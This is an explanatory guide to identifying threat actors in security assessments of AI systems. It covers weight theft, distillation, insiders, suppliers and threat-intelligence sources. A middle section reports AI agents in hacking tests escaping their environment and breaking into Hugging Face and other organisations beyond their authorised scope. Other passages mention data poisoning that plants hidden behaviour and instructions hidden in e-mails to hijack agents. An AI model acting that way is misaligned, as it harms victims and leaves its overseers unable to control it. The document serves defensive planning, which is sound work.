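# Identifying Threat Actors in Cybersecurity Threat Assessments of AI Systems

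## What a threat assessment of an AI system asks

A cybersecurity threat assessment is a structured judgement of who is likely to attack a computer system, why, and with what ability. The system's owner uses it to decide whom to defend against, how much to spend and what to spend it on. The practice is older than modern artificial intelligence. In 2010, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, described a method in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* by which an organisation matches its preparedness to the level of the adversary it faces. They drew partly on the approach of intelligence analysts, who consider what an opponent wants as well as what it can do. Companies that build or run AI now also have to decide whom to defend against, because a trained AI model can cost tens of millions of dollars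 to produce and a thief can steal it as a set of files.

### The basic terms

A threat actor is a person, group, organisation or state that may deliberately attack a system. MITRE and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, often use "adversary" to mean the same thing. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger et al., 2016) describes a range from individuals working alone to well-resourced groups acting for a criminal enterprise or a nation-state. An engineer who deletes a database by mistake is not a threat actor, because the harm is accidental. Security staff use "insider" for a threat actor who misuses legitimate access, such as an engineer who copies a database to a private drive in order to sell it.

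Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers and their methods, collected and analysed to support a decision. Johnson and colleagues distinguish it from raw threat information. An unfamiliar internet address in a firm's server log, for example, becomes intelligence only once an analyst matches it to a machine that a particular group used against two similar firms last month and works out what that means for the firm.

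Attackers' methods are called TTPs, short for tactics, techniques and procedures, which describe the same behaviour in increasing detail. In one scenario from the NIST guide, a crime group takes the public attendee list of a financial conference, picks out accounting staff who may be able to authorise payments, and sends them e-mails carrying malicious software. The tactic is to get a first foothold in the company. The technique is phishing, which means tricking people by electronic message. The procedure is the particular way this group carries out the phishing, including its use of the conference list to choose targets.

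"Threat" itself is a slippery word, and Bodeau and colleagues counted four uses of it in their 2010 paper:

- an adversary or class of adversaries, as in "the nation-state threat";
- a scenario, meaning a chain of events that ends badly, such as an outsider taking over a system;
- a method that an adversary could use, such as stealing a laptop;
- a source of harm of any kind, which brings in natural disasters, human error and structural failure alongside attackers.

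They defined a threat as an adversary, and the word has that meaning from here on. Other bodies define it differently. NIST's definition covers any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and US bank examiners define threats as events. Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018), in *Cyber Threat Modeling*, a survey for the Department of Homeland Security, attribute such differences to the contexts and purposes that each approach assumes. The differences make it hard to compare documents, because a ranking of events and a ranking of groups can both be titled "top threats" and neither helps to check the other.

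### Threat assessment, threat modelling and risk assessment

Suppose a company keeps a trained model on a cluster of servers, with a spare copy on an older backup machine.

Threat modelling, in its narrow sense, identifies how an attack could happen. An intruder might steal an engineer's password, exploit a flaw in the software that serves the model to customers, or attack the less protected backup machine. Threat assessment identifies who might attack, such as a foreign competitor, a criminal gang seeking a ransom, or an engineer about to leave for a rival. Risk assessment combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would cause. The company might conclude that theft from the backup machine is unlikely this year but would make it lose its lead in the market, so moving the backup copy is worth the money.

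NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the chance that it occurs. A risk assessment covers more causes than a threat assessment does. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could result from an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Only the outside attacker and the malicious administrator belong in a threat assessment.

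Bodeau, McCollum and Fox divide the work differently. They use "threat modelling" for the whole process of representing adversaries, scenarios and events, so assessing actors is one part of it. The label matters little as long as someone asks who the attackers are, because a team can map every route into a system in detail and still not know which ones an attacker would bother to use.

### What an attacker may want from an AI system

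The kind of AI model behind a chatbot starts as a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, many processors run huge amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. After training, the developer puts the model on servers where customers can send it requests. Each stage involves something an attacker might want to steal or sabotage.

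Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A thief would also need the architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which helps the defender a little because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a firm that runs one of these models has no reason to keep its copy secret, though it has other things to protect.

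Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes designs for the model itself, ways of improving it after the main training (for instance by training it further on people's judgements of its answers) and tricks for running it faster. With such techniques, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights are also much harder to protect than weights, since an important one may be short enough to explain in a conversation. Experts at the study's workshop thought that one could leak through an overheard phone call or talk at a party.

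Model weights and training methods attract different thieves. Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A gang without processors, data and engineers could do little with a stolen training method except sell it to someone who has all of these. The method may be more valuable than the weights to a rival developer, because it can improve every model the rival builds afterwards.

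Training data is the text, images or records from which a model learns. Much of it is available to others, since developers often collect it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers. But if a hospital tunes a model on private patient files, an outsider may be able to extract some of the files' contents by asking the model well-chosen questions. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), advises treating such a model as sensitive information itself. An attacker may also want to plant misleading examples in the training data, a technique known as data poisoning, which can teach a model to misbehave.

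Access to the running model is valuable even without its weights. Developers usually sell this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. An outsider who collects enough answers can use them to train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distillation is an attack when an outsider does it at scale against the owner's terms. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American systems.

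Computing power means the specialised processors that train and run models, and the data centres that house them. An intruder who controls a cluster can use it for other work, such as running model weights stolen from another company, or shut it down if they only want to do damage.

The newest item is the set of tools and accounts that an AI agent can use. An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can perform tasks such as reading e-mail, changing program code and placing orders, for which it needs permissions. An attacker who inserts instructions into a document that the agent processes may be able to use those permissions without stealing a password. Information can also leak without an attack, because a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase can show users material they are not authorised to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report growing concern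 about such leaks among security staff at leading AI companies.

An attacker can do more with these assets than copy them. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping things unaltered) and availability (keeping things running). The think tank IAPS argues in *AI Integrity* that integrity gets too little attention in AI. An attacker might secretly change a model's weights so that it serves somebody other than its owner. The actor who wants to do that may be quite different from the one who wants a copy, so an assessment has to consider both which asset each actor would target and what they would do with it.

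### AI as the target and AI as the tool

A criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing e-mails to a hospital is attacking with AI. A criminal who phishes an AI company's engineer in order to copy weights is attacking an AI system, even if the e-mail is entirely handwritten. News coverage tends to run the two together. NIST keeps them apart in its draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity, which has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, for using AI in defence and for thwarting attacks that use AI. (NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft in 2026; the project page now bears the name *Cyber SI Profile*, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".)

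Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI overlap. Someone who hijacks a company's own coding agent and has it search for trade secrets is doing both. But the subject here is the AI system as a target. Attackers' use of AI tools is relevant to an assessment of that target only where it changes the rating, for instance because a small group can now do something that used to take a large one.

### Why the attacker's identity matters

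The owner of an AI system needs to know who might attack it because different attackers use different methods. Prompt software updates and a second login step should stop many lone criminals, who can look for an easier victim. An intelligence service that wants one particular model can't switch targets so easily, and it can also bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own candidate hired, or tamper with equipment before delivery.

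RAND tried to measure the gap between what criminals and state-backed attackers can do. It listed 38 ways of stealing model weights and asked experts how feasible each one was for attackers at five levels of resources. Eight were judged probably infeasible for the lower three levels, which run from amateurs up to crime syndicates and insiders, but feasible for the state-backed operations above them. An owner worried only about criminals could leave out the defences those eight require. The scores are rounded expert opinion from 2024, and the experts agreed less about the most capable attackers than about the weaker ones. The count of eight is therefore uncertain, though the gap itself seems real.

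Non-state attackers could therefore use most of the 38 methods. Experts in the later RAND study of algorithmic insights similarly thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless talk by former employees. The attacker's identity hardly matters for basic precautions, since everyone needs them.

Identifying the likely attackers matters most for protections beyond the basics, which quickly become much more demanding. At the top two of the study's five levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company would be foolish to accept all that out of a vague fear of hackers, but it may have little choice if a capable intelligence service has singled it out.

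Knowing who is behind an attack also helps with smaller decisions. It gives a better idea of what the attacker hopes to gain, and NIST notes that knowing an attacker's intent and targeting narrows the set of events worth considering.

### The order of the steps

An assessment of an AI system goes through five steps:

1. List the candidates. The assessor writes down everyone who might plausibly attack, starting from what the system holds and who could use it.
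2. Collect evidence. This means the organisation's own logs and incidents, reports from governments and security companies, and whatever similar organisations are willing to share.
3. Attribute. Where an attack has already taken place, the assessor judges who carried it out and how confident that judgement can be.
4. Rate each actor. MITRE's method rates capability, intent and targeting, while RAND's scale rates the resources behind an operation.
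5. Choose. The owner decides which actors to plan for and, just as deliberately, which to leave out.

An organisation that has never detected an attack will have little to attribute and must rely on incidents at other organisations. Bodeau, McCollum and Fox describe approaches that start with the attackers, the layout of the system or its assets. For AI systems, the assets are a sensible starting point because different attackers could profit from different assets.

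The answers go out of date because both attackers and AI systems change. Attackers respond to defences by waiting, picking a less protected target, committing more resources or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems become more attractive to attack as they grow more capable and more connected. So a company that gives its model access to customer accounts should not rely on a list of likely attackers that it drew up before the change.

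## Listing who might attack, starting from what the system holds

Starting from the system's assets makes the assessor find a reason why each attacker would target the system. This helps to correct for publicity, because a quickly written list of attackers, such as foreign spies, ransomware gangs and disgruntled employees, mostly reflects the news. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007), a paper from the chipmaker Intel, described a "TV news effect": the attackers with the most publicity look like the biggest threat, so a disproportionate share of the defence budget is spent on them.

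### Questions to ask about each asset

For each thing the system holds, the assessor asks who would gain from copying, altering, using or disabling it, and then what access those people already have.

If a system holds a company's secret model weights, a rival developer gains by copying them, because it avoids paying for the data, computing and expertise that went into the original. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, adds a motive for governments, which may want to weaken leading companies in a rival economy.

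A state might prefer to alter the model. IAPS imagines Chinese intelligence poisoning the training data of a popular coding model so that it writes exploitable bugs whenever it detects an American customer. The spies would then reach thousands of organisations through one model instead of breaking into each separately. IAPS thinks a state is less likely to just make a model perform worse, since AI is not yet central to weapons, but expects that to change.

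An extortionist might prefer to disable the model by encrypting every copy of the weights. Someone else might only want to use the model, and a customer's password may be enough for that.

The question about access separates actors who have the same motive. A rival developer with no account has to break in, while one with a few hundred paid accounts can start collecting the system's answers right away. Casey's team at Intel wrote similar questions for interviews with the managers of each system, asking how much skill a person would need to damage the asset, how easily a malicious insider could affect it, and whether the company has vetted the partners with whom it shares information. These questions need little change for AI, except that "partners" now includes firms that label training data.

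The table below applies the questions to a developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access to its model. The motives follow from what each asset can be used for, so an entry means an attack would make sense, whether or not anyone has tried it. The last column covers access instead of motive.

| Asset | State | Rival developer | Criminal group | Activist or lone hacker | Who already has access |
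|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without restrictions; alter it to serve the state | Avoid the cost of training | Sell them or demand a ransom | Publish them; win prestige | Engineers, cloud provider |
| Algorithmic insights | Speed up a national AI programme | Improve every later model | Sell them to a developer | Little to gain | Researchers, former staff, visitors |
| Training data | Plant a hidden behaviour; read private records | Save on collecting data | Sell or extort with personal records | Make the model embarrass its owner | Data suppliers, labelling firms, anyone whose website the developer copies |
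| Access to the running model | Use it under a false identity | Distill it | Resell accounts; run scams | Get forbidden answers | Customers, resellers |
| Computing power | Run stolen models; halt a rival country's work | Delay a competitor, at great legal risk | Use the processors for free; demand a ransom | Shut it down in protest | Data-centre staff, chip and software suppliers |
| An agent's tools and accounts | Read correspondence; plant flaws in code | Read trade secrets | Move money or place orders | Cause a public blunder | Staff who set permissions, makers of connected software |

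The table depends on who owns the system. If a hospital takes a model with published weights and fine-tunes it on patient records, rival developers nearly drop out of the table. Criminals who trade in medical records move to the top, along with people an AI company would be unlikely to consider, such as a patient's estranged husband or the other side in a lawsuit.

### What the ready-made lists contain

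Published lists of attackers are most useful afterwards, for checking what the assessor has forgotten. Shostack (2014) presents several in *Threat Modeling* and warns that many projects have floundered because models of attackers are hard to create. Teams start with a simple type and end up arguing about its resources, such as whether a terrorist with a state sponsor can also use government laboratories.

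NIST has the broadest list. It uses "threat source" for anything that could set off a harmful event, and distinguishes four kinds:

- **Adversarial:** individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers and data.
- **Accidental:** mistakes that people make in their everyday work, such as an administrator deleting the wrong files.
- **Structural:** failures of equipment, cooling, power supply or software, through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond the expected range.
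- **Environmental:** disasters and failures of outside infrastructure that the organisation can't control, such as a flood or a regional power cut.

NIST rates adversarial threat sources on capability, intent and targeting, and the other three types only on how far their effects would spread. A threat assessment therefore uses only the adversarial part of the list.

The adversarial part of the 2012 document suits AI better than one might expect from its age, because it includes competitors, suppliers, partners and customers as well as insiders and states. However, one actor can belong to several of these categories. For example, a rival developer who distills a model through paid accounts is both a competitor and a customer. The distillation may go unnoticed if the security team watches competitors only for break-ins and the billing department watches customers only for unpaid invoices.

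CNAS counts using fraudulent or misrepresented credentials and getting round a provider's geographic or contractual limits as unauthorised access. It also notes that American companies have invested heavily in insider programmes and cybersecurity to protect their weights, and that distillation bypasses those defences. A developer that considered only attackers who might steal the weights could leave out rivals who use distillation instead.

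Resellers are even easier to overlook. They steal accounts or register them under false names, then sell access to them. They may have no interest in the model itself. Their clients may be students avoiding a subscription fee or a laboratory collecting millions of answers, but the developer sees only the accounts. A reseller could count as an outsider, an established group or a customer on NIST's list. None of those categories would prompt the assessor to look for the reseller's client, so the candidate list should include both.

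Intel's Threat Agent Library goes into more detail about people. ("Agent" here means a type of person, and has nothing to do with AI agents.) Intel started it in 2005, after looking for existing definitions and finding none detailed enough. Casey counted 22 types, though the published tables contain 21, among them the competitor, the data miner, the government spy, the mobster and the untrained employee. Eight attributes define each type:

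- intent, meaning whether the person is hostile at all
- access, from inside or outside
- the outcome sought, such as theft, damage or a technical advantage
- limits, meaning how far the person will break the law
- resources, from those of an individual up to those of a government
- skill
- objective, meaning whether the person wants to copy, take, damage or destroy the asset
- visibility, meaning whether the person hides the attack, or only their own identity

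Intel describes the mobster, for example, as an outsider with an organisation's resources and expert skills, who has no regard for the law, hides his identity, and wants to take valuable assets. That made sense for a chipmaker, whose processors were easy to steal and resell. For an AI company, the objective has to change from "take" to "copy". Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may not notice the theft, whereas a chipmaker would eventually miss a stolen crate of processors.

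Casey estimated that the library cut the work on one manufacturing assessment by 30 percent, largely because people stopped debating what each type meant. This is Intel's own estimate for a single project, but it is plausible. Intel kept revising the library. Its *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) added motivation as a ninth attribute, covering both why a person acts and how strongly, and in July 2016 Casey told a mailing list of the standards body OASIS that there were 23 types.

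The published version of the library includes a vendor who sells to the company and a partner who holds its data, but no customer, which is a gap for an AI developer. The data miner, an outside professional who gathers business data, comes closest to someone who distills a model. The library is also limited in that all its types are human.

To illustrate their rating method in 2010, Bodeau and colleagues at MITRE used a shorter list of four types: zealots, insiders, organised crime and nation-states. They divided each type further, for example separating criminals who work mainly online from those with little presence there. They also included two friendly states, one a close ally and the other a partner that might still recruit sympathetic American officials. Most companies would leave friendly states off their lists, but an AI developer with a valuable model should probably include them.

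The four types leave out customers, resellers and rival companies, although the same paper mentions industrial espionage elsewhere. These omissions are hardly a fault, because Bodeau and colleagues wrote that the list was only for illustration and expected each organisation to use whichever classification suited it. But it would be a mistake to copy the four types into an assessment as if they were complete.

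### Insiders and suppliers

"Insider" describes a person's position, and little about their motive can be inferred from it. Eight of the 21 types in Intel's tables have inside access, ranging from government spies and thieves to employees who take shortcuts but mean no harm. An assessor who lists "insiders" as a single entry groups together people with very different motives.

Bodeau and colleagues distinguished the lone insider from one with ties to outsiders, and their scenarios show how outsiders form those ties. In one, a criminal organisation with no hacking skill looks for employees who are resentful or open to blackmail, and gets them to hand over personal records. In another, animal-rights activists find members with friends or relatives at a government agency. A member e-mails one of these employees a birthday card that installs hidden software when opened, so the employee lets the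 activists in without knowing it.

It is better to add a possible insider to each outside actor than to list insiders as a single entry. A rival might hire an engineer who brings files along, and a gang might pay an administrator for a password. A lone insider with a grievance still needs a separate entry. Intel's *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (2015) adds that a spy inside a company can electronically impersonate a colleague to reach information the colleague controls, so an employee's own permissions are a poor guide to what they could steal.

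The number of insiders to consider depends on the asset. A company can restrict its weights to a few named accounts, but algorithmic insights are spread through code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. For algorithmic insights, the insiders therefore include nearly everyone in the research building and possibly visitors.

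Suppliers need the same treatment, because an AI system depends on a long chain of them. No Starch Press follows the chain from the free software libraries that engineers import during training, through the databases where a model looks up documents, to the cloud provider and the processor makers. A supplier can attack its customers itself, or an attacker can break into an honest supplier and wait for customers' systems to install the next update automatically. The assessor therefore has to list both the supplier and anyone who might want to attack through it.

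In an elaborate scenario from Bodeau and colleagues, a hostile state gains control of a subsidiary and makes it the main supplier of computer chips to a government department. The state also has covert links to the department's maintenance staff and has won over two small firms that write some of the department's software. A state with those resources would be on the list of attackers anyway, but the scenario adds the chip supplier, the maintenance staff and the software firms as places to look for it.

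AI systems have a wider supply chain than ordinary software because they also depend on training data. IAPS cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Many developers train on text copied from public websites. Anyone who can publish a few hundred pages may therefore be a supplier to a future model, without a contract and without the developer knowing who they are.

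### An AI agent that nobody ordered to attack

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to, and OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to the models' pursuit of a narrow test goal. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it.

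Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, also during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

For the victim, such an agent is most like an adversary. Hugging Face had to find and shut out an intruder, as it would have with human attackers. IAPS therefore lists misaligned AI agents, whose aims differ from what their developers intended, alongside states, insiders and terrorists. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, likewise advises organisations to plan for AI as a highly capable threat actor. On a strict reading, NIST's definition excludes AI agents, since they are not individuals, groups, organisations or states.

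If the assessor does class the agent as an adversary, it needs ratings for capability, intent and targeting. Capability is easier to rate than intent because developers test for it. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, observes that a rogue agent need not be malicious and may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope. MITRE's definition of intent also includes the consequences that an adversary wants to avoid, such as exposure for a spy or prison for a thief, and it is far from clear what a given agent would avoid. The agent's target may also depend on its assigned task, which someone could change at short notice.

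For the company running the agent, "insider" fits better, because the agent starts with legitimate access to the company's machines and then exceeds it. Casey's library includes a close human equivalent, the reckless employee, who knowingly circumvents safeguards to get a job done but intends no harm. Treating the agent as an insider leads to familiar precautions, such as giving it few permissions, recording what it does, and requiring a person's approval for anything serious. Background checks don't help, though. The label also makes no sense from the victim's side, because Hugging Face had never given the models legitimate access.

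One could also call the event an accident, since people set up the test and did not want this result. The company would then look for the human error and correct it, which is worth doing. But NIST rates accidents only by how far their effects spread, so the company would not assess how skilled the agent is or what it might try next. Those questions matter because an agent may look for another way when its first attempt fails, unlike an administrator who deletes the wrong files by mistake.

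The label "structural failure" has the same weakness, although its definition fits rather well, since the agent is software that behaved outside its expected limits. The label makes the developer responsible for building better containment and training the model differently. It also encourages engineers to treat the problem like disk failure, whose rate they can estimate from thousands of earlier disks. A new model has no such record, and unlike a disk, it can search for weaknesses in its containment.

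The law does not settle who is guilty when an AI agent attacks without orders, so calling the agent an adversary in a threat assessment implies nothing about guilt. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that the basic British offence of computer misuse requires a person who acts "with intent to secure access" to a program or data, which is hard to apply to an agent acting without orders. In the United States, Alston & Bird consider it clear that a human who knowingly did what such an agent does would commit a crime, but much less clear what follows when the agent does it. Cohen and colleagues treat the liability of the company behind the agent as an open question.

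Threat assessments should probably list AI agents twice. A company that runs agents should enter its own as insiders without malice. Any organisation with systems on the internet should enter other people's agents as outside adversaries and rate them mainly on capability. An agent that carries out a criminal's orders, or that a criminal has hijacked, needs no separate entry, because the criminal is the threat actor. The victim often won't know in the first few days whether a criminal is behind the agent, but it needs to shut the intruder out without waiting to find out.

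### Actors that no list contains

Most lists of attackers come from past incidents or from other lists. Shostack describes one that the telecoms company Verizon drew from its own breach data, with three types of attacker: organised crime, state-affiliated groups and activists. The security firm Securosis used a slight variation that added competitors. The Department of Homeland Security adapted Intel's library into a list of 16. Each reviser can correct the previous list, but an actor whom nobody has yet caught is likely to be missing from all of them.

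An author's purpose also narrows a list. IAPS wrote about national security, so its main threat actors include terrorists but not ordinary criminals or rival companies. That list suits its subject but would be a poor starting point for a firm selling a customer-service chatbot.

Casey recommended choosing attackers by their attributes before looking at their names, partly because names bring preconceptions. For distillation, the assessor would write down "someone who can hold many accounts, wants answers in bulk and has the processors to train a model on them". A foreign competitor fits that description, but so do a domestic start-up, a university laboratory and one of the developer's large customers. An assessor who began with "Chinese competitor" would probably not have considered the others.

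Even a carefully chosen set of attacker attributes depends on someone asking what the system is for. In 2020, according to No Starch Press, attackers got past AI-powered infrared cameras in a South African wildlife park, and four rhinos died. NIST, Intel and MITRE do not name poachers among their types of attacker, but any ranger could have said that poachers would gain if the cameras failed.

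## Gathering threat intelligence and judging how far to trust it

A list of candidate threat actors shows who would gain from attacking a system, but not whether any of them is trying to. The assessor next looks for evidence of attempts in the organisation's own records and in what outsiders have seen.

### What each source can show

An organisation's own logs are usually the only evidence about attacks on its particular system. Records of logins and file transfers may show someone guessing passwords or copying an unusually large file. An AI company can also record requests to its model, and a few hundred accounts that send similar questions day and night may point to distillation. But someone who logs in with an engineer's real password looks just like the engineer in the logs. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) add in *A different cup of TI?*, a study of paid threat intelligence,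 that any single organisation sees only a small part of what attackers do. Picking out the most relevant signals instead of the most obvious ones also takes skill.

Gathering threat intelligence also takes a lot of labour. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who turn attack data into intelligence and found that they mostly work by hand. The researchers then gave three language models the traces of 49 malicious programs and five replayed attack campaigns. The models separated attackers' traces from harmless activity better than fixed rules did, but they recovered only a fraction of the traces that analysts had labelled. Newer models may miss less, but for now, a model's failure to find an attack in the logs is weak evidence that nobody broke in.

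Security teams also set up decoys, such as a fake model server or a password in a file that no employee needs to open. Nobody has an honest reason to touch a decoy, so nearly every visit is suspicious, and the visitor's behaviour gives some idea of what they want. But most visitors to a decoy on the open internet will be automated programs that scan every address they can find, and an attacker who already knows where the real model weights are can avoid the decoys.

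Organisations in sharing groups tell each other about attacks, and many industries have a formal group called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that news often came earlier from companies in the same sector than from paid suppliers. But members hold some information back. Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement in which 67 percent of security vendors analysed threats but only 17 percent shared intelligence. In their own study, 17 of 18 practitioners had trouble keeping sensitive information out of what they shared. AI developers may find this even harder, because a developer that explains how thieves nearly reached its model weights also reveals to rivals how it stores them.

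Government advisories can draw on secret intelligence and confidential reports from victims. They are hard to check, because agencies are unlikely to publish evidence such as intercepted messages. Advisories can also be late. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that searches social media for early warnings, and compares it with six public feeds over 31 days. For eight software flaws, the system found evidence of exploitation before the US government added them to its list of exploited flaws. Across all six feeds, the system was ahead on only 18.7 percent of the 1,126 items that also appeared in them.

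OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people who misuse their models. A developer can read what an attacker typed, so these reports can describe aims and working habits in unusual detail. They cover only the accounts the developer caught, and mostly concern people who use AI to attack someone else. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and has an interest in looking vigilant. The parts most useful for assessing an AI system describe attacks on the developer itself, such as distillation.

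Security firms investigate break-ins for their clients and run monitoring software on clients' machines, so they can connect attacks on different victims. What they see depends on who those clients are. Bouwman and colleagues found that the reports of two leading suppliers dealt mainly with governments, armed forces and financial companies. Subscriptions to original intelligence from the big suppliers cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, although the firms publish a small share of their reports as marketing. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 69 percent of intelligence teams used news and media sources. The "TV news effect" that Casey described at Intel can therefore return at this step, even if the assessor avoided it when drawing up the list.

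### How much paid intelligence misses

Researchers rarely get to examine expensive threat intelligence, because suppliers forbid customers to pass it on. Bouwman's team got access when one member became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading suppliers. They collected 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. An indicator is a trace that points to an attacker, such as an internet address, a web domain or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

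Both suppliers said they tracked the same 22 threat actors. For those actors, on average, only 2.8 percent of the internet addresses, 4.0 percent of the domains and 2.5 percent of the file fingerprints appeared in both suppliers' data. The highest overlap for any one actor was 21 percent. When both suppliers reported the same indicator, one was on average about a month behind the other, though that figure is based on only a few dozen cases.

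The overlap between the two suppliers' lists gives a rough estimate of how much each may be missing. Suppose they hold 100 domains between them, 52 each, with four in common. Each has then found four of the other's 52, or about 8 percent. If they searched independently, each would have found about 8 percent of all the domains the actor used. They probably don't search independently, since they watch different clients, so each may have found more than 8 percent. Even so, a lack of reports from one supplier is weak evidence that an actor has been idle.

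In 14 interviews, security professionals who bought threat intelligence valued small, carefully selected feeds because these saved analysts' time, and few worried about what the feeds left out. That makes sense for a team that answers alarms all day, but an assessor who wants to know which actors exist has more reason to worry about omissions than about false alarms.

Public feeds have similar problems. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) compared public and commercial feeds and found significant limits in coverage and accuracy. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) compared eight types of source that defenders can use. Public reports from large security firms had the best coverage of any single type, at 29.6 percent. When those reports were excluded, advisories from the US government's computer emergency team had the best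 coverage, at 27.8 percent.

Paying for more sources increases coverage, though nobody knows how much is still missed. Bouwman's comparison found little overlap between paid suppliers, so a second subscription should bring mostly new material. Fewer than 1 percent of the paid indicators appeared in any of four free feeds. The infrastructure study, which did not test paid subscriptions, seems to get this backwards when it takes the small overlap as a sign that they would add little.

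### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE's ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers have used against computer systems. It also has profiles of attacker groups, which list their known names, techniques and software. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version contains 182 groups and 61 campaigns, and adds several techniques that involve AI. MITRE's staff build the profiles from published reports, so ATT&CK lacks any information those reports miss.

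ATLAS is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems. The May 2026 version lists 101 techniques under 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). ATLAS also contains step-by-step case studies of real attacks and of exercises in which researchers or hired testers attacked a system to see whether it could be done.

The published totals for ATLAS case studies combine real attacks with exercises. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 33 case studies in September 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 20 new ones from the project that ended with the April 2026 release. The training company EC-Council gives the highest figure, 68, in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* None of these sources gives the number of real attacks, so the 68 case studies can't be read as 68 attacks. ATLAS does mark each case study as an incident or an exercise, and an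 assessor should count only the incidents as evidence of what attackers do.

MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means an attacker has used it. The grades help an assessor avoid treating a laboratory result as a sign of an impending attack.

ATLAS can only be as complete as the reports it receives, and victims have reasons to keep quiet. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group funded by companies, therefore set up AI Incident Sharing. Its website, which opened in September 2024 (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024), lets organisations report incidents involving AI. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes the aim as sharing anonymised information about attacks and failures. Anonymity should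 make victims more willing to report, but it also removes details that an assessor would want, such as what kind of company the attacker chose.

The other AI collections are thinner or serve a different purpose. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues reviewed them in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and rated ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but it records harm of every kind, including the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Its field for an attacker's intent is optional, and contributors fill in such fields inconsistently. The AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 weaknesses and ten incident reports. Security firms have documented some malicious model files on Hugging Face, though Krawczyk and colleagues found the coverage very limited.

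### Sorting threats by theory and evidence

So few attacks on AI have been recorded that an assessor who considered only known cases would leave a lot out. But researchers have made too many attacks work to consider them all. *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, in which the assessor asks both whether the attack could happen to this system (the theory question) and whether attackers have already done it somewhere (the evidence question).

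Suppose a shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The shop downloaded a published model and has not trained it on its own data. It runs the model on rented machines shared with strangers, and its software loads only model files of a type that can't contain program code. The agent reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds.

| | Could not happen to the shop | Could happen to the shop |
|---|---|---|
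| **Has not happened anywhere, as far as anyone knows** | Low priority: working out private facts about the shop's training data | Medium priority: flipping bits in a shared machine's memory to alter the model |
| **Has happened somewhere** | Medium priority: hiding malicious code in a model file | High priority: hiding instructions to the agent in an e-mail |

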